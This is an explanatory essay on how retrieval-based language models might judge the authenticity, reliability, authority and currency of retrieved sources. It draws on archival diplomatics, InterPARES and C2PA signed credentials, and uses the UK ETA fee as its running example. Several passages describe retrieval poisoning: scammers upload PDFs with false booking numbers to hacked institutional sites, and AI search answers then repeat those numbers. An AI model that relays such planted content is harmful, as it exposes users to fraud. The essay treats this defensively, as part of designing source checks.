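# How language models should judge the authority and currency of the sources they retrieve

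## Authentic, reliable and current: the terms and the retrieval process

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini now answer many questions by searching the web or a private store of documents and reading the results. Either the model must judge which texts to believe and whether they still apply as it reads them, or the system's designers must do so beforehand by controlling what the model can read. Archivists and historians have worked on much the same problem with written records for more than three centuries, and their terms are more exact than the everyday word "trustworthy", which covers several different qualities.

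A traveller might ask in December 2026 what a UK electronic travel authorisation (ETA) costs. Visitors who do not need a visa need this digital permission for a short stay. The British government's page *Get an electronic travel authorisation (ETA) to visit the UK* lists a price of £20. A search can also turn up an undated stored copy of that page that still lists £16. A third result might be a PDF on a university's website with a price of £95 and a telephone number for ETA bookings. This PDF would be a planted source, which is a document that someone has put where a system will retrieve it, in order to change the system's answers.

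The PDF is invented, but fraudsters do use this method. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that they break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and upload PDFs full of false customer service numbers. Google's AI answers have then presented those numbers as the official lines of major travel companies. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) reports that researchers detected similar campaigns against 374 well-known brands.

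Commercial resellers also cost travellers money. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Google promised to label ads for unofficial visa providers*, looked at 16 websites that sell visas and travel permits and found that they charged 2 to 30 times the official price. One customer complained of paying around $150 for the £20 ETA. A reseller's page may well state the reseller's own price correctly, but it is a bad source for what the government charges.

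A good answer tells the traveller that the fee is £20 for someone applying now, and cites the government's page. Picking the most official-looking result is not enough, because the stored copy looks just as official and the PDF sits at a genuine university address. (There is one clue against the PDF on the official page, which states that the visa authority does not take ETA enquiries by telephone.) A system should not treat £16 as simply false either, because it was once the correct fee. A record of *Apply for an electronic travel authorisation (ETA)* (2025), the same government guidance as it stood in March 2025, lists a fee of £10 and a rise to £16 on 9 April. The Local's *UK to hike price of electronic travel authorisation for foreign travellers* (2026) dates the next rise, to £20, to 8 April 2026. The validity interval of the £16 fee, meaning the period during which a statement, rule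 or recommendation applies, is therefore 9 April 2025 to 7 April 2026. For a traveller checking a receipt from the summer of 2025, £16 is the right answer.

### From the question to the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to read before it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks the process into seven steps. A simpler outline is enough for judging sources: the system collects documents, splits them into passages, ranks the passages, and gives the best ones to the model, which then writes the answer.

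The system, or the search engine behind it, first gathers documents and builds an index, a structure that makes them quick to search. The index holds copies, which start to age at once. Web archives keep old copies on purpose. The National Archives' *Limitations of the UK Government Web Archive* describes all web archives as snapshots of what was online and open to the crawler, the program that visits and saves pages, when it visited. A 2025 snapshot of the ETA page accurately records the page as it was then but gives the wrong fee for today. Copies can also outlast corrections, as the researchers in the Globes report found when AI answers kept drawing on cached versions of planted posts that site owners had removed.

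The system then splits each document into passages, called chunks, whose length is measured in tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested non-overlapping passages of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens, discarding any with fewer than 20. For each size, it recorded whether the passages still contained the correct answer, because an answer can be lost at this stage, before any search begins.

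A date can be lost in the same way when a system splits a page into passages. In the March 2025 version of the ETA guidance, the fee appears roughly 300 words above the date of the last update. If passages are 140 tokens long, or about a hundred words, the fee and the date end up in different passages. The date is also near the foot of the page, so it can fall in the short passage left over at the end, which a rule against very short passages would remove. The stored copy that gives the fee as £16 shows no date, and careless splitting can leave the fee from a dated page without one too.

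Ranking begins when the system turns a question into one or more search queries. It may reword the question, break it into parts, add related terms, or have a model draft a hypothetical answer and then search for text that resembles the draft. It compares the queries with the index by exact words, which works well for names and numbers, and by meaning, which catches paraphrases. For the comparison by meaning, software has converted every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Many systems then re-rank the results by sorting the best candidates again with a second method.

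None of this measures age or origin. The £16 and £20 versions of the ETA page have nearly the same text, so they lie at nearly the same distance from any question about the fee. The hypothetical answer could even make retrieval slightly worse, since a model trained on the £16 fee is likely to write £16 into its draft. Re-ranking helps only if it adds new information. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that it had little measurable effect, and attributed this partly to the second method relying on much the same similarity scores as the first.

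The system next pastes the selected passages into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. Metadata matters at this step. It is data about a document, such as its author, publisher, dates and version, as distinct from the document's text. A human reader who opens a web page sees the address, masthead and layout without trying, but the model receives only what the designers put in the prompt. If they include only bare sentences, nothing in the prompt shows whether "An ETA costs £16" or "An ETA costs £20" is more authoritative or current.

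Last, the model writes its answer, ideally with a citation for each claim. A citation lets the reader trace the figure back to a page, but it doesn't show that the page should be believed. An answer of £16 is still wrong even if it correctly cites the stored copy.

### What the model already knows

Before it receives these passages, the model has learned a great deal from its training texts, which stop at a date called the training cutoff. If the cutoff was in January 2026, those texts would often have given the price of an ETA as £16, or £10 in older ones, and perhaps mentioned the government's stated intention to charge £20 one day. The model could not have learned from them when the increase to £20 took effect.

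A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. The traveller's question can produce both kinds. The official page differs from its stored copy, and it also differs from what the model learned if the figure in the training data was £16.

Whether a model should believe a document or its own memory ought to depend on why the two differ. One may be older, one may be mistaken or dishonest, or they may not really conflict at all, as with a reseller's price and the government's fee, which are answers to different questions. The example rules out the simplest fixed rules. A model that always believes the document answers £20 when it reads the official page and £95 when it reads the PDF. If it always believes its memory, it avoids the £95 figure but gives the traveller an out-of-date price.

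Training texts can also disagree, so that a model's answer without retrieval changes with the wording of the question. A retrieval system cannot detect this disagreement in the documents it handles, because it shows up only as inconsistency in the model's answers.

If nobody else has written about a subject, neither the model's memory nor other pages will contradict a planted page. Futurism, a technology news site, recounts how a BBC reporter named Germain posted an article to his own blog about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. The trick relies on AI tools searching the web for whatever their training data lacks.

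### Diplomatics

The older approach to such problems is diplomatics, the study of how documents come into being, what form they take and how they reach later readers. The name comes from *diploma*, an old word for a charter. Heather MacNeil, in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* (2004), traces the discipline to the seventeenth century, when scholars wanted a way to test medieval charters that sovereign authorities had issued, or appeared to have issued. The charters contained legal claims that had to be confirmed or refuted.

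Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine, set out the method of diplomatics in *De re diplomatica* in 1681. He worked out the correct form of a genuine document for a particular time and place, so that a reader could compare a doubtful charter with it. He also printed facsimiles of two hundred originals, with his reasons for accepting them. The method depends on knowing what the supposed issuer's documents normally look like and how its officials normally make them. The traveller who distrusts a page with a booking line, knowing that the visa authority does not handle ETA enquiries by phone, is using a simple form of the same method.

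In the nineteenth century diplomatics became an auxiliary science of history. During the 1980s archivists began to take responsibility for records still in use as well as old ones, and in 1987 Paola Carucci applied diplomatic analysis to the current records of the Italian administration, including ordinary working documents and whole files. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, then examined in six articles between 1989 and 1992 whether the old concepts still fitted the paperwork of modern bureaucracies, and concluded that they did. A modern record, like a medieval one, has a legal and administrative setting, an act that gives rise to it, persons who take part, a procedure and a form, though each looks different now.

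MacNeil acknowledges that understanding a record requires looking at its context, and that context has no natural limit, because every description of it leaves something out and adding the missing part creates more context to describe. An investigator therefore has to choose which parts to examine. Similarly, a designer must decide whether a system should check a page's address, its author, its earlier versions, the site's owner or the pages that link to it, since the system cannot check everything.

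Archivists have since begun to work on AI directly. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, describes a project with 101 partner organisations in 42 countries that aims, among other things, to bring record-keeping concepts into the development of AI. Its members had to begin with vocabulary. Archivists talk about records, in which data are the smallest meaningful units, while AI specialists talk about data and mean any organised information, factual or not.

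### Authenticity and reliability

In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Luciana Duranti drew the distinction that matters most for retrieval. A record is authentic when it is what it claims to be and nobody has tampered with it since its makers finished it. It is reliable when it can stand for the facts it reports, because of who made it and how. Her example is a certificate of citizenship. If the certificate is reliable, an official can treat it as though it were the fact of the person's citizenship, and need not investigate the person's history.

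Duranti's example of an electronic message shows most clearly that a record can be authentic without being reliable. No rule prescribes what the message must contain, and no procedure governs how anyone creates it. If the sender adds an electronic seal or a time stamp, the recipient can be confident that this is the message as sealed, so it is authentic. It is no more reliable than before, because the seal doesn't show that the sender knew the subject or was entitled to record it. A later article, *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001), makes the related point that a digital signature, despite its name, works as a seal rather than a signature, letting a reader verify where a record came from and that it is intact.

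The same reasoning applies to copies. A certified copy of a rough draft is only as reliable as the draft. Much the same is true on the web, where a system may establish beyond doubt that a blog post is the text its author published without learning whether the author was right.

Both properties can also fail at once. Duranti describes how a Canadian inquiry in the 1990s into the deployment of troops to Somalia asked for the message logs of the national defence headquarters. The commissioners found empty entries and missing or duplicated serial numbers. Investigators could not establish whether anyone had tampered with the logs, because the operations centre had no standard procedure for the log, its security did not work, and staff tended to bypass an awkward system. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record of what had passed through the centre.

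According to Duranti, readers may presume that a record's content is true if the record is both authentic and reliable. That presumption can be wrong, since a careful official can still write down a wrong figure, but authenticity alone supports much less. In 1995 she complained that the makers of electronic records were putting their effort into seals and time stamps and neglecting how people created the records. She wrote that "Authentic, unreliable records are of no use to present and future users". This is a good warning against equating a verified origin with true content, but it is perhaps too strong, since an authentic record of an unreliable statement is good evidence that someone made the statement.

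### Accuracy, authority and currency

A document is accurate if its statements are correct, whereas its reliability depends on how people made it. Neither guarantees the other, since a blogger may guess the ETA fee correctly and a competent clerk may mistype it. But reliability is usually the best evidence of accuracy that a reader has.

Authority is a source's competence and standing to settle the particular question asked. Duranti's 1995 article treats it as part of reliability. That works for a record in its own file, where the record and the question belong together, but search separates them. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has authority on what an ETA costs but almost none on what a reseller charges for filling in the form. The university whose website hosts the planted PDF has authority on its own admissions and courses, but its reputation would have no bearing on travel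 fees even if it had written the PDF itself.

(Archivists also speak of "authoritative records", and mean something else. In Duranti's 2025 lecture the marks of such a record are reliability, accuracy, authenticity and usability, with no reference to a particular question.)

A document is current if what it says still applies at the time the question is about. Currency is separate from all the other questions, as the January 2026 edition of the Home Office's *Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) factsheet* (2026) shows. The responsible ministry published it, there is no sign that anyone tampered with it, and its statement that an ETA "currently costs £16" was accurate. That statement stopped applying on 8 April 2026, and the same sentence in the April edition of the *Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) factsheet* (2026) gives the cost as £20.

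When the January document lapsed on 8 April, its makers, text and history of custody stayed the same, so even an expert who examined only the document could not have discovered that it had lapsed. At most, the reader would have found a hint in a sentence about the ministry's intention to raise the fee to £20 at some future time. Unlike authenticity and reliability, which depend on a document's past, currency depends on what has happened since, so the evidence for it generally has to come from somewhere else. This may be why diplomatics, which is usually concerned with what was the case when somebody wrote a charter, is less useful here than on the other points.

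Dates in the metadata are of limited help. The web address of that January factsheet contains "november-2025". Duranti notes that a single electronic record may carry the date its author gave it, the dates it was sent and filed, and the date of each later retrieval, and all of them can be correct. The traveller needs a different date, 8 April 2026.

### Two measures

In experiments on how models handle misleading text, the flip rate is the share of a model's correct unaided answers that become wrong after it reads a misleading document. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly unaided and a misleading document turns 20 of those 80 answers wrong, the flip rate is 25%. The calculation leaves out the other 20 questions, which the model got wrong unaided, so that it doesn't count ignorance as being misled.

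The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence for a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds on the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a search would find an undated page listing £16 90% of the time if the fee were still £16, and 60% of the time if the fee had since gone up, because old copies stay online. The ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so someone who began with even odds that the fee was still £16 should now put the chance at 60%.

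## Establishing what a retrieved document is and where it came from

Before a system decides whether to believe the official ETA page, its stored copy or the PDF, it has to work out what each of them is. The fullest archival checklist for this comes from InterPARES, a research project on preserving electronic records that Duranti directed from 1999 to 2002, with nine national archives among its members. The project's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity, the attributes that distinguish a record from every other record, and integrity, which means that the record is complete and uncorrupted in all its essential respects.

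### Identity

InterPARES distinguishes a record's author, writer, originator and addressee, which web pages often conflate. It also lists the record's subject, four kinds of date, links to related records, and attachments. Each attribute has a rough counterpart on the web.

| Attribute | Archival meaning | What a system can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The person or body with authority to issue the record, or in whose name it goes out | The publisher named on the page |
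| Writer | Whoever composed the words | The byline |
| Originator | The holder of the electronic address that the record came from | The domain name |
| Addressee | The intended recipient | A stated audience, such as applicants or investors |
| Action or matter | The business that the record belongs to | The title, or a case or form number |
| Chronological date | The date that the author or the author's system put on the record | The publication date and version number |
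| Transmission date | When the record left the place where it arose | The time stamp in a site's news feed |
| Received date | When the addressee got it | The date on which the crawler fetched the page |
| Archival date | When the creator officially filed it | The date of its entry in the issuer's list of publications |
| Archival bond | The link to other records of the same activity | A reference number, the canonical address, links to other versions |
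| Attachments | Separate documents that form part of the record | Linked PDFs and data tables |

For the ETA page, the author and the originator are both the British government, and the writer is an unnamed official. For the planted PDF, the originator is a university and the purported author is a booking service. That mismatch is a useful clue, but it also occurs on legitimate pages.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin. The story belongs to NPR, the American public radio network, and local stations republished it. On Aspen Public Radio's site, the originator is the station, the author is NPR and the writer is Huo Jingnan. One "author" field in the page's code links to a profile of Huo on the station's site, so a system that read only that field might mistake the story for local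 reporting. On Nevada Public Radio's site, the same field is empty, although another field contains Huo's name.

The dates are even less reliable. The Nevada and Aspen copies list modification times of 9:01 and 9:20 on 30 October, while Huo's story on Jefferson Public Radio's site lists one on the afternoon of 31 October. These times don't show whether anyone changed the text. Another field gives the publication time as 3:00 in the Aspen copy and 2:00 in the Jefferson copy, both labelled as universal time. They are almost certainly the two stations' local times for the same moment, 9:00 universal time. A system that used the labels as given would date Jefferson's publication an hour before Aspen's.

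The archival bond connects the three copies. They have the same NPR story number and the same canonical address, a line in a page's code that gives the address of the preferred version, here on npr.org. InterPARES found that many of the record systems it studied did not capture the archival bond at all, so the web does rather well by comparison. A canonical address can also reveal that an author has a stake in the subject. Muck Rack's *AI gives millions of answers every day. Here's where they come from* (2026) appears in the news section of a Seattle television station's site, but its canonical address leads to the blog of Muck Rack, which sells public relations software. The station's copy is dated 13 August, while the canonical address contains "may-2026".

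The operator of a web page sets its canonical address, so a dishonest operator could list an address at npr.org. A system should therefore open the address and check that the same text is there.

Sometimes a system can find the originator but not the author. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 answers from seven chatbots about American elections, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The chatbots named the publications, but that is of little use to a voter who cannot tell who issues them.

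### Integrity and the eight benchmark requirements

A record can keep its integrity even if some of its bits change. InterPARES considers a record essentially intact if the message it exists to communicate is unaltered. For an email, the text with its author, addressee, receivers and date can be enough, whereas a copy of a map must keep its colours and layout. Similarly, a retrieval system can safely strip the menus from the ETA page, but flattening a table of fees into a line of numbers may destroy the message even if every character is kept.

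To support a claim of integrity, a record should name the office that handled it and the office responsible for the official version, and note any later annotations and technical changes. The nearest equivalents on a web page are the name of the responsible department, a correction notice and a statement that the text came from a scanned PDF.

These attributes make up the first of eight benchmark requirements, which an archive uses to assess records that somebody else has created and kept.

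| Requirement | What the record's creator should do | Nearest sign on the web |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | State the identity and integrity attributes and keep them linked to the record | Author, date and version on the page and in its code |
| A.2 | Control who can create, change, move or destroy records | Whether strangers can post or upload files to the site |
| A.3 | Prevent, discover and correct loss or corruption | Correction notices; traces of a break-in |
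| A.4 | Protect records against decaying media and changing technology | Old addresses that still lead to the right document |
| A.5 | Establish the form of document for each procedure | A close match with the issuer's other pages of that kind |
| A.6 | Where records need authentication, set rules for who does it and how | A certificate or signature |
| A.7 | Identify the authoritative record among several copies | The canonical address, or a note on which version prevails |
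| A.8 | Pass on the necessary documentation when records leave the system | Bylines, dates and reference numbers that survive republication |

An archivist can interview the creator's staff and inspect the audit trail, a log of what people did to each record. A search system can do neither. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, MacNeil reports that the organisations InterPARES studied protected their records mainly with passwords, access rights, rules against changing finished records, audit trails and backups. These protections aren't visible on a web page, so an outsider has to rely mostly on A.1, A.5 and A.7, which a forger can imitate.

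A.5 is also hard to apply across institutions. MacNeil, who chaired the group that wrote the requirements, reports that it tried to identify the formal elements an authentic record of each type must have, but failed because they depended too much on the institution and the procedure. She suggests going back to special diplomatics, the branch of the discipline that studies one issuing office at a time. This is a reason not to give a retrieval system a general rule such as "authentic pages have a byline and a date". A government fee page without a byline is unremarkable if that department never prints one, so it is better to compare the page with others from the same issuer.

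### Presumption and verification

The more benchmark requirements a record satisfies, and the more fully it satisfies each, the stronger the presumption that it is authentic. This presumption is an inference from known facts about how the record was made and kept. MacNeil writes that the standard is circumstantial probability, not certainty.

The same document also sets three baseline requirements for an archive that issues copies of records in its care, and here the archive must meet all three. It must keep unbroken custody of the records under working security controls and ensure that copying leaves their content unchanged. It must document each reproduction, including the date, the person responsible and anything the copy fails to reproduce. Its catalogue must describe how the records have changed since their creation.

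The two standards differ because the archive controls the whole process when it certifies its own copies, but can only use whatever evidence has survived when it assesses someone else's records. A missing item therefore weakens the case for someone else's records without destroying it. When the archive certifies its own copies, however, good backups cannot make up for a month in which nobody knows who had access to the files.

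Retrieval systems both assess other people's pages and keep copies of them in an index. A cumulative standard is the only practical one for assessing the pages. For the copies, the designer can meet every requirement by recording when the crawler fetched each page, which page each passage came from, and what the software discarded. Losing this information breaks the chain of custody within the system itself.

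Some benchmark requirements are much stronger evidence than others that a web page is genuine, so a model should not simply count how many the page meets. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of a ministry's genuine pages have its standard layout, and so do 80% of forgeries. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, so the layout is very weak evidence. If the ministry's home page links to 90% of its genuine pages and 1% of forgeries, a link has a likelihood ratio of 90. A model should give the most weight to evidence that the page's maker cannot easily produce.

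If the presumption is weak, an archivist can go on to verification, a detailed examination of the record itself and of reliable information about it from elsewhere. Most of the methods that InterPARES lists have a web version:

- Archivists compare the record with a copy preserved elsewhere. A system can compare a page with an archived snapshot.
- They look for the record in a register of incoming and outgoing documents. A system can look for a page in the issuer's own list of publications.
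- They analyse the text. A system can test whether names, amounts and reference numbers fit the issuer's other documents.
- They study audit trails. Some sites publish a page's edit history.
- They ask a trusted third party. A system can check a telephone number against the company's own site, which it must reach independently of the document in doubt.

Verification takes extra searches and time, so it makes sense to save it for weak presumptions and for answers that could cost the user money. The PDF with the booking line fits both cases. It would fail at the second step, because the visa authority does not list it anywhere.

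### Copies

InterPARES distinguishes three types of copy. A copy in the form of an original is identical to the original but was made later. An imitative copy reproduces the content and form, but a reader can always tell it from the original. A simple copy reproduces only the content. *Diplomatics* (1989), the first of Duranti's six articles on modern records, gives examples. If an employer signs a second, identical letter of reference, that letter is a copy in the form of an original. A photocopy is an imitative copy, and a transcript made as a memory aid is a simple copy.

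When a publisher offers the same file at a second web address, the second file is a copy in the form of an original. An archived snapshot with the archive's banner across the top is an imitative copy, and text pasted into a forum is a simple copy. A syndicated article falls between an imitative copy and a simple one, because it keeps the words and usually the byline but takes on another site's design.

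An instruction to ignore copies and find the original is hard for a system to follow. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* explains that no electronic original survives, because storage keeps only digital components from which software reproduces the record each time. *Copy theory* (de Fremery and Buckland, 2022) observes that the documents we depend on daily are ordinarily copies, such as the copy of a driving licence that goes to an insurer. In practice, "the original" on the web means the version that the issuer currently offers.

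A passage that a retrieval system puts in a prompt is a simple copy, a kind that Duranti's 1995 article calls highly unreliable. *Where's Waldo?*, an essay from the American library research council CLIR, distinguishes two senses of "copy": something a copying process produced, and something that stands in the right relation to its origin. Everything that comes out of a photocopier is a copy in the first sense, but only a faithful reproduction is a copy in the second. The same is true of text that software extracts from a PDF.

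Some copies are more reliable than their originals. In Roman municipalities, officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and Duranti notes that this public procedure gave the register copies, the *gesta municipalia*, a high degree of reliability. An official was responsible for each register entry and followed a set procedure, while only the parties stood behind the private original. A company's accounts in a public registry have a similar advantage over the same accounts on the company's website, which the company can replace without notice. A web archive gives a page only part of this benefit. It fixes the text and the date of capture, but no official has taken responsibility for what the page's owner wrote.

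The age of a copy is also a poor guide to its value. Students of medieval charters traced which copy descended from which, and a late copy taken directly from the original could be worth more than an earlier copy of a copy. In 1989 Duranti suspected that tracing copies would be fruitless for modern documents, though she left the question open. Search has given the method a new use, because a system that finds the same figure on six pages has to determine whether five of them copied the sixth.

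### What AI systems cite

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether AI search tools can identify a document. In February 2025 the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. Google's ordinary search returned the original within the first three results for every excerpt, but the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

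Republished copies were one cause. Although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, its paid version cited syndicated copies for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts, and its free version cited an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The researchers ran each query only once, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's tools. Later in 2025, a European Broadcasting Union study found sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

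Newer models can often answer correctly without citing the original source. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 90.4% right and never cited the BBC. GPT-5 got 85.0% right and cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%, which may only mean that its crawler complies less with the BBC's restrictions.

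Using another source does little harm when it repeats the same fact, but sometimes it reports a slightly different one. Of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, 32.7% arose because the chatbot had found a relevant source with different details. A BBC Hindi article put Indian merchant mariners at 7% of the world's workforce, while English maritime sources gave 10–12%, and a model answered from the English ones. The researchers took the BBC article as the standard, so the 10–12% figure was not necessarily false, but a page on the same subject cannot replace the document that the question is about.

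Many originals are probably missing because the websites that host them block AI crawlers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI search cites websites that block Google's AI crawler significantly less often than ordinary search lists them. A system that isn't allowed to read the original can still cite the copy as a copy and give the original's canonical address beside it. Users seem to want this, since *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that reviewers who examined the sources behind AI answers repeatedly asked for the primary source. Some systems make sources harder to check. Suzgun and colleagues found that Gemini's citations were redirect links that hid the destination from automated analysis.

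Always preferring the primary source would go too far, though. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) points out that secondary sources are appropriate when the primary one is in doubt. It adds that designers still need methods for telling which cited pages are primary.

### A statistic on three pages

Suppose a user asks for a country's unemployment rate in the third quarter, and the search returns three pages. The national statistics office's page gives 4.4%. An article on a local newspaper's site and an undated post on a personal blog both give 4.1%, so a majority vote would choose that figure.

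The statistics office's page is on the office's own domain, has a release number and matches the office's other releases, so it is very likely authentic. It is marked "version 2" near the top. The newspaper article has a news agency's byline, and its canonical URL points to the agency's site, where the system finds the same text. The article is therefore a faithful copy of the agency's, which attributes the 4.1% figure to the statistics office and quotes the release number.

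The blog post gives no author, date or source, so there is almost no basis for a presumption. Comparing the texts helps more, because two of the post's sentences are identical to the agency's, including a misspelling of the labour minister's name. The post is therefore very probably a copy of the agency article and adds no evidence for the 4.1% figure.

The remaining conflict is between the office's page and the agency's article. An archived snapshot of the office's page from the day of the article shows version 1, with a rate of 4.1%, so the agency reported the release correctly and the office revised it afterwards. The system can now answer that the rate is 4.4%, revised from 4.1%, and cite the office. If the snapshot had already shown 4.4%, the agency would most likely have made a mistake. Without a snapshot, the system could still report the office's current figure, but it would lack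 the evidence to explain why the agency's figure was different.

### Where the analogy fails

Archivists define a record as a by-product of practical activity, such as a payment entry that a clerk makes because the office needs it to do its work. They presume that records are authentic if their creator relies on them in the ordinary course of business, since an organisation that falsified its own working papers would disrupt its own work. Most web pages are not records in this sense. Their owners usually write them for strangers to read, often to sell or persuade, and need not rely on them for anything. The InterPARES criteria are well suited to online court judgments, company filings and minutes of meetings, which are records. For a blog post or a product review, the criteria can help to establish who published it and when, but they provide no similar reason to trust it.

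Records also have a fixed form and stable content. MacNeil reports that surprisingly many of the systems in the early case studies did not appear to contain records, largely because their contents kept changing. Many web pages change even more. A shop may show two visitors different prices at the same moment. Two crawlers would then retrieve different pages, and neither would be a corrupted version of the other.

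Custody is the weakest point. Archivists accepted a paper record as authentic if it had been in continuous custody. For digital records, InterPARES had to extend this idea to an unbroken "chain of preservation", which also covers the software that stores, retrieves and displays the record. The chain ends with a trusted custodian, who has no reason to alter the records and can stop others from doing so. An ordinary web page has no such custodian. Its owner may have good reason to alter it and no duty to tell anyone, and anybody can republish it. A web archive can act as a trusted custodian from the moment of capture, but it cannot vouch for the page's earlier history.

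MacNeil suggested that archivists dealing with changeable systems worry less about whether a record is fixed and more about whether the system tracks its changes. By that standard, a Wikipedia article that hundreds of people have edited is easier to assess than a company page that looks as though it has never changed. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version, with the date of each edit and the account that made it, while the company can overwrite its page without leaving any record of the change.

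## Checking signed provenance data such as Content Credentials

A publisher can sign a document so that readers can check who issued it and whether it has changed since. A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A forger can copy a ministry's layout, byline and reference numbers, but cannot produce a valid ministry signature for a different text.

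The leading standard for signed provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls the data Content Credentials. Provenance is a document's origin and the history of its custody and changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the coalition to two earlier projects, one at Adobe and one at the BBC and Microsoft. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that attaches Content Credentials. Adobe builds them into its Creative Cloud software, and image generators add them to their output.

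### How a manifest is built

One set of credentials is called a manifest and, according to version 2.3 of the *Technical Specification* (C2PA, 2026), consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time or an edit. The claim lists those assertions with a hash of each one, which is a short string that software computes from data and that changes if the data changes. The signature covers the claim, and through the hashes it protects every assertion. If somebody alters the camera model, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they alter the claim as well, the signature no longer matches the claim.

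One assertion has to tie the manifest to the content, or anyone could move a genuine manifest to another file. This hard binding is a hash of the whole file or of specified parts of it. A manifest can also include a soft binding, which is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a set of features that stay much the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Software can use a soft binding to find a manifest that has been separated from its file. But two different files may share a fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint proves much less than a matching hash.

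Many files are made from other files, which the standard calls ingredients. Suppose an agency photographer takes a picture with a signing camera and a newspaper's picture editor crops it. The editor's software writes a new manifest that records the crop and lists the original photograph as an ingredient, and it normally keeps the camera's manifest in the file too. The newest manifest, called the active manifest, contains the binding that matches the cropped picture. A reader can trace the ingredients back to the camera, though the manifests contain only what each program recorded.

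### The five checks

Suppose a crawler downloads a signed PDF with a table of government fees. A program called a validator now has to check the signature, the certificate, the time stamp, the certificate's revocation status and the content. (The specification lists these phases in no particular order, though a validator needs the time stamp before it can finish judging the certificate.)

The validator tests the signature with the public key in the file. A match shows that nobody has altered the claim since the holder of the private key signed it, but this check alone doesn't identify that holder.

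A certificate links the key to a named holder. The validator follows the chain of issuing authorities up from the certificate until it reaches one on its trust list. C2PA maintains a default list, introduced in January 2024, for certificates issued to hardware and software. The user may therefore see the name of a camera or editing program rather than that of the ministry or newspaper behind the file. Under the specification, a validator should also let its user add other lists, and it may offer a private store of certificates, similar to an address book. These options are probably more useful for retrieval than the default list, since a designer could add the certificates of the courts, ministries and statistics offices that the system relies on.

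Certificates expire, so the validator has to establish when the file was signed, and it cannot rely on the signer's own claim. An independent time-stamping authority can sign a statement that it received a particular signature at a particular time. If the file has such a time stamp and the validator trusts the authority, the certificate only needs to have been valid at that time. Without one, the validator checks the certificate against the current date, and the credential fails as soon as the certificate expires.

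An issuer can also revoke a certificate early, for instance because someone has misused the key. The signer's software can attach a recent confirmation from the issuer that the certificate is still good. If the file contains no such confirmation, a validator that is online may check with the issuer, but it does not have to. It can report that it skipped the check and still accept the credential.

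Finally, the validator computes the hash of the PDF and compares it with the one in the manifest's hard binding. If the two differ, either the file has changed since it was signed or the validator has found the wrong manifest, and the check doesn't show which. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but it is a reason to look for another copy.

The specification defines three grades for a validation result. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is valid if the signature also verifies, it was signed while the certificate was in date, and the validator found no evidence that the certificate had been revoked. It is trusted if the certificate also traces back to a trust list.

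### What a valid credential shows

If every check succeeds, the checks establish whose key signed the file and that the covered content has not changed since, but not that the content is true. C2PA's guiding principles exclude any judgement about whether provenance data is good or bad. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, or establish that a photographed scene is real. A signer with a legitimate certificate can also sign a misleading statement. Duranti made the same point thirty years earlier with a sealed message that was authentic but no more reliable for being sealed.

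The word "authenticity" in C2PA's name can mislead. The specification defines it as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. Archivists also require an authentic document to be what it claims to be. If a stranger writes a letter in a ministry's name and signs it with his own valid certificate, the letter meets C2PA's definition but not the archivists'.

In the ETA example, if the Home Office had signed its January 2026 factsheet, the file could still validate today even though its £16 fee is out of date. The fraudster behind the planted PDF could have made it with signing software, and the PDF might well then have a valid credential naming that program. The credential would be correct, because the program did make the file, but it wouldn't show whether the booking line is real. A system therefore has to compare the signer with the purported author, and telling a model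 only that a credential is "valid" is close to useless.

### Text and web pages

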